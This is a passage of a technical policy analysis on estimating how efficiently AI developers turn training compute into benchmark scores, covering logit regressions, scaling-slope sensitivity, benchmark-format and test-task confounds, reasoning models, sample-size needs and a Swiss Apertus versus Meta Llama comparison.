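Points per FLOP, the benchmark score divided by the training compute, is a misleading measure of efficiency. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens each, so the larger model took ten times the compute. They score 98 and 114 on Epoch AI's index. By points per FLOP, the smaller model is almost nine times as efficient, even though the same team trained both with the same methods.

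Dividing a model's score by its compute is a poor measure of efficiency because scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount to the score, so the ratio nearly always favours the smaller model. Percentage scores are also capped at 100, so a model that already gets 95% can gain at most five points, however much compute its developer adds.

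### From a score to an efficiency factor

A better measure is the compute a reference developer would have needed to get the same score. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) calculates this from a regression on 809 models. Its main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test with ten options per question. The calculation has four steps.

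**Correct for guessing.** If $s$ is the raw score and $r$ the score from random guessing, the corrected score is

$$y = \frac{s - r}{1 - r}$$

With ten options $r$ is 0.10, so a raw score of 55% becomes 50%.

**Take the logit**, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$Y = \ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right)$$

The logit is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. It stretches the scale near both ends, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.

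**Fit the logit against compute** across many models:

$$Y = a + b \log_{10} C$$

The slope $b$ is the gain in logits from ten times more compute. Mertens and colleagues add terms for the release period and the developer, and get a slope of 0.79. At that slope, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

**Convert the gap into compute.** Suppose two models used the same compute $C$ and one is ahead by $d$ logits. The weaker developer would match it with some larger amount $C'$, which satisfies

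$$a + b\log_{10} C' = a + b\log_{10} C + d$$

The efficiency factor is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$M = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\,d/b}$$

The S-shaped curve behind the logit is an assumption. Mertens and colleagues got nearly the same results with two asymmetric versions of it, but the slope matters far more.

### One comparison, three slopes

In a hypothetical example, a leading lab released a model in June 2023 that was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 64% on a ten-option test. A national programme released a model in December 2024 that was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 55%. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 60% and 50%, so the lab's model leads by 0.405 logits.

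The lab had ten times as much compute as the national team, so at a slope of 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute, it should have scored 0.789 logits higher. Its actual lead is 0.384 logits smaller than that, so the national team did better than its compute alone would predict. But the national team also had 18 more months of shared algorithmic progress to draw on. In the regression, models from the later period score 0.692 logits higher than models from the earlier one at equal compute. After adjusting for this, the lab is ahead by $0.692 - 0.384 = 0.308$ logits, which means it got about $10^{0.308/0.789} \approx 2.5$ times as much out of each operation.

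Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on 122 models from major developers, and then on the smaller and larger halves of that group, split at the median compute. Each run gives its own slope and its own allowance for the release date. The invented pair then comes out like this:

| Models behind the fit | Slope | Allowance for date | Lab's remaining lead, in logits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
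| Major developers, smaller models | 1.096 | 0.257 | −0.434 | National team 2.5 times more efficient |
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 0.308 | Lab 2.5 times more efficient |
| Major developers, larger models | 0.467 | 0.799 | 0.737 | Lab 38 times more efficient |

The scores, compute and dates are the same in every row, but depending on the row, a minister could conclude that the national engineers are better than the lab's or that they are incompetent.

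The slope distorts the estimate so much because the calculation uses it twice, first to adjust for the lab's extra compute and then to convert logits into a compute factor. The date adjustment adds to the problem, since in compute terms it amounts to 1.7-fold progress for the smaller models and 51-fold for the larger ones. The figure for the smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

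A better comparator removes much of this uncertainty. If both models had used the same compute and come out at the same time, a lead of 0.405 logits would make the lab 2.3, 3.3 or 7.4 times more efficient, depending on the slope. That range is still wide, but the lab would be more efficient whatever the slope. So a national model is best compared with one close to it in compute and release date, even if that rules out the most famous rival.

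National models in the 10²⁴ range probably belong with the larger models, where the slope is lowest and the factors are biggest. But that slope has a standard error of 0.116, so anything from about 0.24 to 0.69 is plausible. It may also be too low, because Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of parameters and tokens for several large proprietary models. Random errors in compute flatten a fitted line, and a flatter line inflates every factor calculated from it.

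### Loss curves, capability scales and parameter counts

Researchers who train their own models usually skip benchmarks and compare loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises:

$$L = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$E$ is the part that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. For two models with equal compute, the efficiency factor of the better one is

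$$M = \left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - E}{L - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Loss needs no correction for guessing and does not saturate the way a test does. However, the exponent relating loss to compute causes the same difficulty as the slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small models, while DeepMind's 2022 scaling study found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. If a model's removable loss is 10% lower than the reference, the effective-compute factor is 3.1 with the smaller exponent and 2.0 with the larger.

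Loss also depends on the text used to measure it and on how a model splits that text into tokens. If a Swiss model and an American one split text differently, their losses per token are not comparable. Either model could also look better on text that resembles its own training data. Outsiders can measure loss on a common text for open-weight models like Apertus and Llama, but rarely for closed models.

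Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extracted a capability scale from benchmark results that already existed. They took 77 base models from 21 families, a family being one developer's models of different sizes, and looked for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the scores. A single dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, capability $S$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

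$$S = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f$$

Both the slope $\theta_f$ and the starting level $\nu_f$ differ from family to family. The factor by which family 1 outperforms family 2 is then

$$\log_{10} M = \frac{(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\log_{10} C + (\nu_1 - \nu_2)}{\theta_2}$$

If the slopes differ, $M$ changes with $C$, and no single number describes how much better one developer is than the other. Checking whether the slopes differ requires models of several sizes made the same way. Many national programmes train only one or two, which is too few to tell whether a developer's line is steeper or just higher.

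An index like Epoch AI's is easier to use because it covers hundreds of models, but a point on it does not correspond to a fixed multiple of compute. Llama 2 70B used ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored 15 points higher. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on about 15 trillion tokens each, and the larger model used nearly nine times the compute and scored 6 points higher. A five-point lead therefore corresponds to 2.1 times the compute at the Llama 2 rate and 5.7 times at the Llama 3 rate.

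Those rates are unstable. In an earlier version of the index, whose newest models date from December 2025, Epoch AI placed the two Llama 3 models less than three points apart. The uncertainty is also greatest for weaker and older models, a group that includes most national models. The 90% interval for Falcon-180B runs from 103.6 to 118.6 points, an almost tenfold range of compute at the Llama 2 rate.

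Capability per parameter is a popular alternative because parameter counts are easy to find, but it isn't a sign of training skill. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B with a ninth of the parameters, but Meta trained it on more than seven times as many tokens. The two therefore took similar compute, 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the newer model looks nine times better per parameter but about the same per operation. Capability per parameter still matters to a ministry planning a public chatbot, because a small model trained for a long time is much cheaper to run.

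### Does one factor hold at every scale?

All these conversions are simplest if a better method multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss.

They mainly compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted lines to the largest budgets of 2017 gave a factor of about 77, so the saving from the transformer depended on the user's compute budget.

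Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, which developers did after DeepMind published an improved rule in 2022, also depends on scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured in logarithms. The total reconstructed gain is a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023 but less than 100 for small models, so developers with big budgets got most of the benefit.

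Measured efficiency growth also depends on the reference architecture. Mixture-of-experts models are estimated to be about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. If a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and other recent papers have taken up the finding. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats it as a change in the exponent, so that the advantage of better methods keeps growing with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme version, in which capability depends on algorithm quality $A$ and training compute $T$ as

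$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose a lab and a national team both have algorithms of quality 100, but the lab has 100 units of compute and the team has 10. Capability per unit of compute is 100 for the lab and 10 for the team. The efficiency residual would show a tenfold gap in know-how even though both groups know the same things.

That paper's experiments are too limited to support its claim that the single-multiplier model is conclusively refuted. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several powers of ten. They also admit that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as transformers. When they removed four post-2017 improvements from a modern transformer, the efficiency gap between the two versions stayed nearly constant as compute grew. A single factor may therefore be a fair approximation for comparing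 two teams that both train transformers. But the experiments did not cover data selection, mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, and today's developers differ in all three.

Evidence from finished models doesn't settle whether newer methods favour large compute budgets. If they did, the slope would have risen over time. Mertens and colleagues found that it went from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.80 in the latest, but the uncertainty on the change was larger than the change. Until there is better evidence, reports should give an efficiency factor together with the compute at which it applies and the reference model.

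### Picking a test

In theory, the logit solves the problem of the 100% ceiling, but it also magnifies small errors near the ends of the scale. At a slope of 0.79, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 1.12 times as much compute, while a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 3.4 times as much. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone moves a score of 97% by about three quarters of a point, and a few wrong answers in the marking key would do the same. At the bottom of the scale, a model that scores at the level of random guessing has no usable logit.

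So both models should score near the middle of the test's range. This is hard to arrange when comparing a national model with the frontier, because on a test hard enough for Claude Fable 5, the national model may score no better than chance. Using several tests of different difficulty helps, provided that both models score in the middle range on some of the same tests.

Comparing scores also requires asking every model the questions in the same format. In one of the two common formats, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the other, called cloze, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared older and newer models at equal compute on ARC, a set of school science questions. The two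 groups scored equally in the cloze format, but the newer models led by 12 points when the prompt listed the options. Switching formats produced a similar jump on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Scores from different sources are often based on different test formats. For a maths test, Mertens and colleagues had to combine results from prompts with four worked examples and results from prompts with none. Some of their MMLU-Pro scores came from the developers themselves. Mixing scores in this way may be tolerable in a sample of 809 models, where one odd score has little effect, but a comparison of two models has too few scores to average out such errors.

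### Training on the test task

The gap between formats pointed to a wider problem, which is that a developer can raise a score without adding knowledge by giving its model practice at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because the model never sees the actual questions. A developer might include exam-style exercises in the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, which is to train a classifier to recognise documents similar to benchmark examples and keep the 10% of the text that it ranks highest.

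Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two popular tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school maths, and divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. An analyst would normally attribute that gap to algorithmic progress. If the 0.79 slope applies, going from 50% to 57% on a four-option test is equivalent to using about three times the compute.

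The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, while the newer ones hardly improved at all. The difference between the groups fell to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

To check whether practice was the cause, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and left other copies untouched as a control. The fine-tuned copies led by 9 and 22 points, similar to the real leads. Giving both groups the practice removed the leads again.

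One of their robustness checks regrouped the models by language, which makes it directly relevant to national comparisons. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This gap, which could be mistaken for a large national difference in skill, also disappeared after the models had equal practice on the benchmark tasks.

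The correction worked less well on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the slopes above, where the newer models' lead shrank from 3.6 points to 2.4 and remained significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut the test down to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. So the practice has to resemble the test, and it isn't clear how much of the remaining lead is real.

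Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each one. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. After fine-tuning, one underlying dimension explained 86% of the variation in scores, which makes a single measure of capability more defensible than it was in Ruan's data. A base model's loss before fine-tuning also predicted its scores afterwards. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

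Giving models equal practice requires choosing what they practise on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on a standard maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, from which the model learns the format. The model then answers the test questions many times, and training rewards answers that match its own most common answer to each. Repeating this with a different starting question changed the score by less than a point.

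Wang and Heckel used the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The reported scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model's, but the gap nearly vanished after equal preparation. Only the version that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much stronger R1 model kept an advantage. Practice with the task therefore does not explain all of the gains, and training on a stronger model's outputs can produce a more lasting one.

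Scores after equal practice are the better choice for measuring tacit know-how. Knowing how to prepare a model for a test is also a skill, but the method is public and the practice takes few resources, so a team that lacks the skill could catch up in a week.

### Base models, chatbots and thinking time

Equal practice works best on base models, because their scores don't depend on uncounted post-training. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, so chatbots can be compared where no base model exists.

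Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, while training Apertus alone took 6 million chip-hours. A ministry could therefore have its own model and a handful of open-weight rivals tested this way at very little cost. It could not do the same with the best models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because those companies don't release their base models.

Reasoning models' scores are harder to convert into effective compute, because these models use extra compute every time they answer. R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3 and, by Epoch's estimate, took only about a fifth more training compute, yet it scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index against 133.1 for V3. At the Llama 3 rate, that 6.6-point gain corresponds to a tenfold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the general shift to reasoning models was also equivalent to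 about a tenfold increase in compute. If an analyst counts only training compute, DeepSeek's engineers seem to have become several times more skilled in under a month.

Some of that gain comes from better methods, and some comes from letting the model write more before it answers. A 500-token answer from R1 takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a 10,000-token answer takes 20 times as much. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their data because they had no record of this inference compute.

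The omission is getting more serious. Epoch AI notes that the frontier has advanced faster since 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A national programme that released an ordinary chatbot in 2026 would trail the frontier partly because its model doesn't reason before answering. To separate this effect from skill at pretraining, a tester can turn reasoning off in models that allow it, or give every model the same token limit per question and report how scores change as the limit rises.

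## How much efficiency varies between developers

Mertens and colleagues built their regression to find out whether some developers get more out of their compute than others. They found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each operation as the average small developer, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. It is much less clear that skill explains these differences.

The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores and parameter counts come from a public leaderboard kept by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The leaderboard didn't record training tokens, so the researchers collected those counts by hand. They found counts for 211 base models and gave each fine-tuned model the count of its base, which covered 770 leaderboard entries. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI.

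The regression splits each model's logit score $Y_i$ into parts:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the effect of the release period, $\nu_j$ is the effect of the developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for an individual model. There are three release periods, each nine months to a year long. Ten prominent developers each have their own effect. The others fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the reference.

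Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer effects explain 14 to 18% in the headline result, and the release period explains less. The model-specific remainder is 47%, so factors specific to each model explain more of the variation than its developer does.

### The ranking and its error bars

Dividing a developer's effect by the slope converts it to a compute factor, as before. The table gives the factors calculated from the published coefficients, first for all models and then for the 61 largest from the ten developers.

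| Developer | All models, against small developers | All models, against DeepSeek | Large models only, against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 27 | 0.000006 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 10 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 13 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
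| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |

All ten beat the small developers, partly because of how Mertens and colleagues chose them. Seven qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one that scored above 30% after correction for guessing. The researchers added OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because their models were well known and performed well.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. For OpenAI, the 95% interval runs from five times less efficient than the small developers to more than 500 times more efficient. Microsoft's published error is far smaller, but implausibly small. The errors are clustered by developer, and a regression with a separate effect for each company fits each company's average exactly, so the error calculation leaves out any luck in Microsoft's average.

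Among large models the order changes almost completely. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 27-fold to 1.3-fold, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic take the top three places. Nvidia falls from first to last, by a factor too unreliable to take literally. With 10²⁴ FLOP and a late release date, the predicted score, corrected for guessing, is 46% for a Microsoft model and 7% for an Nvidia one. One or two Nvidia models that scored near chance could produce a gap this large, because the logit stretches small differences at the bottom of the scale.

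Much of the remaining change in rankings probably occurs because the slope is much flatter among large models. A company that mostly trains very large models will fall below the line fitted to all 809 models and look inefficient, while a company known for small models will look efficient.

Restricting the comparison to large models doesn't produce a trustworthy ranking either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, yet xAI leads the large-model column in the MIT data. The two sources cover partly different models, since the MIT data end before Grok 4, but a ministry looking for a company to learn from would draw opposite conclusions about xAI from them.

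### Compute errors at both ends of the table

DeepSeek's last place is odd for a company famous for efficient engineering. Part of that fame comes from methods that make training faster and cheaper without changing the number of operations, so a FLOP count doesn't measure their benefit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two of these methods: training in 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication between chips with calculation.

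A counting error probably explains more. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 18 times too high because it counts total instead of active parameters. If every DeepSeek model in the data were overcounted that much, the corrected factor would be about 41 instead of 2.3, not far below Microsoft's. The real correction must be smaller, because some of DeepSeek's models are not mixtures of experts and others activate a larger share of their parameters.

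Nvidia's Minitron 4B appears in the study at 10^21.4 FLOP, as the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15%. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15.6 billion parameters and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens, using the original model as its teacher. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only this retraining. The original model had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times more.

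Leaving out the compute used to train a parent model reverses one finding. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed for a 15% score fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With the parent included, Minitron took about six times more compute than Flan-UL2. Counting all of the parent's compute is somewhat harsh on Nvidia, since one parent can yield several small models. Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving for a family of three models at 1.8-fold, which is useful but much less than 50-fold.

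### Data, teachers and engineers

Even with perfect compute figures, the developer effects would reflect more than skill. Mertens and colleagues call them "secret sauce", and their definition includes fine-tuning strategies, "high-quality datasets, teacher models, or engineering excellence". Engineering excellence is the closest of these to tacit know-how. A company can buy a dataset, and anyone with an account can query a teacher model, even if the terms of use forbid training on the answers.

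Microsoft's efficiency is hard to judge because its best-known models in this period, the Phi family, learned largely from text that other models had written. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that earlier Phi models "largely distill the capabilities of a teacher model", namely GPT-4. Microsoft's total includes none of the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

The Phi teams could fairly reply that making good synthetic data is itself a skill. Phi-1.5 drew on about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text, seeded with 20,000 hand-picked topics. Its report, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), describes the work as "intricate iterations" that take more than raw computing power. Phi-4 later beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 56% to 51% on a test of graduate-level science questions, which copying alone would not easily explain. Some of Microsoft's factor of 60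 may well be know-how, but the regression can't show how much.

A developer's measured efficiency also depends on the choice of test. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 70% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 64% with more than seven times the compute. After pretraining, Phi-4 was 10 points better than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but slightly worse on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

The same company can also use quite different training recipes. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models, so a factor for Microsoft estimated mostly from its Phi models is a poor guide to that team's efficiency.

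Tacit know-how should last as long as a team stays together and keeps practising, whereas an advantage based on a secret recipe should fade once others work it out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites the MIT result as a reason to think that some advances may never spread to other developers. Epoch AI cites evidence that advances do spread. Within months of OpenAI announcing o1, several other labs produced reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. The regression can't show whether a developer's advantage lasts or fades, because it gives each developer one constant effect for the whole two and a half years. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to let the effects change over time.

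### How much of the frontier is compute

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing the top model of the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 logits. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute increased about 5,000-fold, which corresponds to 2.9 logits at their slope. On those figures, the increase in compute predicts a larger gain than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

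An outside estimate puts GPT-4.5's compute at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. The conclusion would hold even if the true number were ten times lower, because compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 logits gained. The conclusion is more sensitive to the slope. At the large-model slope of 0.467, the 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about two-thirds of the gain. With both that slope and the lower compute figure, it explains about half.

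The researchers also repeated the analysis without the 16 models that had LifeArchitect.AI estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the latest period, with a corrected score of 73.2%, or 1.84 logits above Llama 2 70B. They credit compute with 1.5 of those logits, but they count V3's total parameters, which distorts this result more than any other. V3 actually used about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which is worth 0.47 logits, or a quarter of the gain. The rest must come from better methods, better data or DeepSeek's own skill.

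That second comparison is more relevant to a national programme, because few governments can try to match GPT-4.5's budget, but several have trained models with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. At that scale, compute alone seems to explain much less of the progress since 2023.

### Slower and faster estimates of shared progress

An efficiency gap can be attributed to a developer only after subtracting the progress that all developers shared. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the earliest period and the latest, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those periods.

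All of the increase came in one step, though. The effect is 0.702 logits for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.692 for the following nine months. These estimates show no improvement in shared methods after mid-2024, which is hard to believe, but their errors leave room for some growth. Some of the 7.5-fold gain may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions, because the step came at about the time that training on test tasks spread, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dated to about November 2023.

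Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers only models that reached some capability level with less training compute than any model before them. It fits a line through these records at each level. The median line gives a 16-fold improvement in efficiency a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold.

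Part of the difference arises because MIRI includes gains from post-training. Using record-setting models also raises its estimate. A model is most likely to set an efficiency record when its developer was skilled, its training run was lucky, it was distilled from a stronger model, and its compute count is incomplete. Minitron 4B set a record of this kind. When Mertens and colleagues tracked records in their own data, the compute needed for a 15% score fell 50-fold among major developers, but 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

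Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these attempts and estimates growth of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Its author's earlier work assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than that earlier work estimated. The MIT regression allows for differences between developers, which is a point in favour of its lower figure.

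*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the high scores attainable at each level of pretraining compute after normal post-training. These scores hardly changed over time for most tasks, with maths the main exception. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress in maths, 11-fold on a set of hard competition problems.

These disagreements affect any assessment of a national team's efficiency. Suppose the team releases its model a year after the leading model used for comparison. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, the team should have needed 3.5 times less compute to reach the same score, or 60 times less if it improves 60-fold. The team would therefore look about 17 times less efficient under the faster estimate.

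### How many models a verdict takes

The study's most useful number for judging a national programme is the spread in efficiency among models from the same developer. After Mertens and colleagues removed the effects of compute, release period and developer, they found that among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even though these companies have plenty of money and experience.

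If the scatter is roughly log-normal, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\log_{10} 41}{2.56} \approx 0.63$$

A model one standard deviation above its developer's average is 4.3 times as efficient as that average, and a model two standard deviations above it is 18 times as efficient.

If a national developer's only model looks three times less efficient than a leading lab's average, the range of two standard deviations either way is wide. The developer's own average could be anywhere from 54 times worse than the lab's to six times better, so one model can't support a claim about the team's skill.

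More models narrow the range, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. For a gap of $g$ to equal two standard errors, a developer compared with a fixed reference needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\log_{10} g}\right)^2$$

models. A fixed reference means that the lab's average is already known exactly. If it also has to come from a sample, each side needs twice as many.

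| True gap in efficiency | Models needed against a fixed reference | Models needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 | 35 |
| 3-fold | 7 | 14 |
| 5-fold | 4 | 7 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 4 |

Even with seven models, a real threefold gap would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time, because random error is as likely to put the estimate below the threshold as above it. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes 14 models when comparing against a fixed reference, or 28 in each group when comparing two groups.

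The models also have to be independent. A base model and the chatbot made from it share a training run, so they count as little more than one observation. Two models of different sizes trained on the same data share any mistake in choosing that data.

The standard deviation of 0.63 may be too high for a careful comparison. The data include errors in the compute figures, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Minitron 4B, and models that were never meant to do well on a general knowledge test because their developers specialised them for something else. If clean data on general-purpose models brought the standard deviation down to 0.3, two models would be enough to detect a threefold gap against a fixed reference. For the maths problems, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 186-fold apart, which raises the standard deviation to 0.89, and the same comparison would need 14 models.

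### Adding national developers to the data

Mertens and colleagues did not estimate an effect for any national developer. Any state-backed models in their sample are in the "other" groups with start-ups and university projects, and the data end before the release of Apertus and A.X K1. But they published the dataset and code, so a ministry's analyst could add the missing models and estimate a separate effect for each programme. The researchers did much the same for IBM, Mistral and Tencent as a check, and their results hardly changed.

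The analyst should first replace total parameters with active ones and add the compute of any parent model. For example, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute made Falcon 3 3B by cutting down a larger Falcon model. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) lists the smaller model at 0.1 trillion training tokens, against 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. An analyst who counted only the 0.1 trillion would conclude that the institute used 180 times less compute than Alibaba for a model of the same size.

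Estimating a separate developer effect isn't useful for a programme with only one model in the data, because the regression would fit that model perfectly and attribute everything the other variables don't explain, including luck, to the developer. It makes more sense to omit the effect and compare the programme's model with those of the major developers. Their models vary around their own developer's average with a standard deviation of 0.63, so about 22% are at most a third as efficient as that average.

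## Apertus and Llama at equal parameters and tokens

Switzerland's Apertus 70B and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models took about the same amount of compute to train, which is unusual when comparing a national model with a leading lab's. They are all dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and they all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so each took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any difference in their scores therefore has to come from something other than the amount of compute.

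### Checking Meta's inputs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3 and 3.1, describes a dense 70-billion-parameter model and a pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. The Swiss team compared its finished chatbot with a later version, Llama 3.3. Meta's model card for that version, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, also lists about 15 trillion tokens, and 7.0 million chip-hours. Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on chips of the same generation. If Meta's hours cover only pretraining, its H100s ran at about 25% of their 16-bit peak, which is low but believable.

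The Llama 3.3 model card gives a figure of 39.3 million chip-hours (quoted in Willison, 2024), which appears to cover the whole Llama 3.1 family, including the model with 405 billion parameters. An analyst who used this figure for the 70B model would understate Meta's efficiency by a factor of more than five.

Meta published no base model for Llama 3.3, so comparisons of base models have to use Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same parameter and token counts.

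### One pair of models, seven factors

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran both chatbots through the same testing software and averaged the results in seven categories. The table converts each gap between the chatbots' scores into an efficiency factor in two ways.

| Category | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Factor at a slope of 0.79 | Factor at Llama's own slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 66.7 | 62.0 | 1.8 for Apertus | no usable slope |
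| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 69.6 | 2.9 for Llama | 5 for Llama |
| Knowledge | 61.8 | 71.6 | 3.7 for Llama | 5 for Llama |
| Mathematics | 51.6 | 68.6 | 8.1 for Llama | 11 for Llama |
| Instruction following | 75.0 | 89.8 | 23 for Llama | 9 for Llama |
| Reasoning | 55.2 | 80.8 | 36 for Llama | 11 for Llama |
| Coding | 60.0 | 85.7 | 57 for Llama | 51 for Llama |

For knowledge, the two averages correspond to 0.481 and 0.927 logits, so the factor is

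$$M = 10^{(0.927 - 0.481)/0.79} \approx 3.7$$

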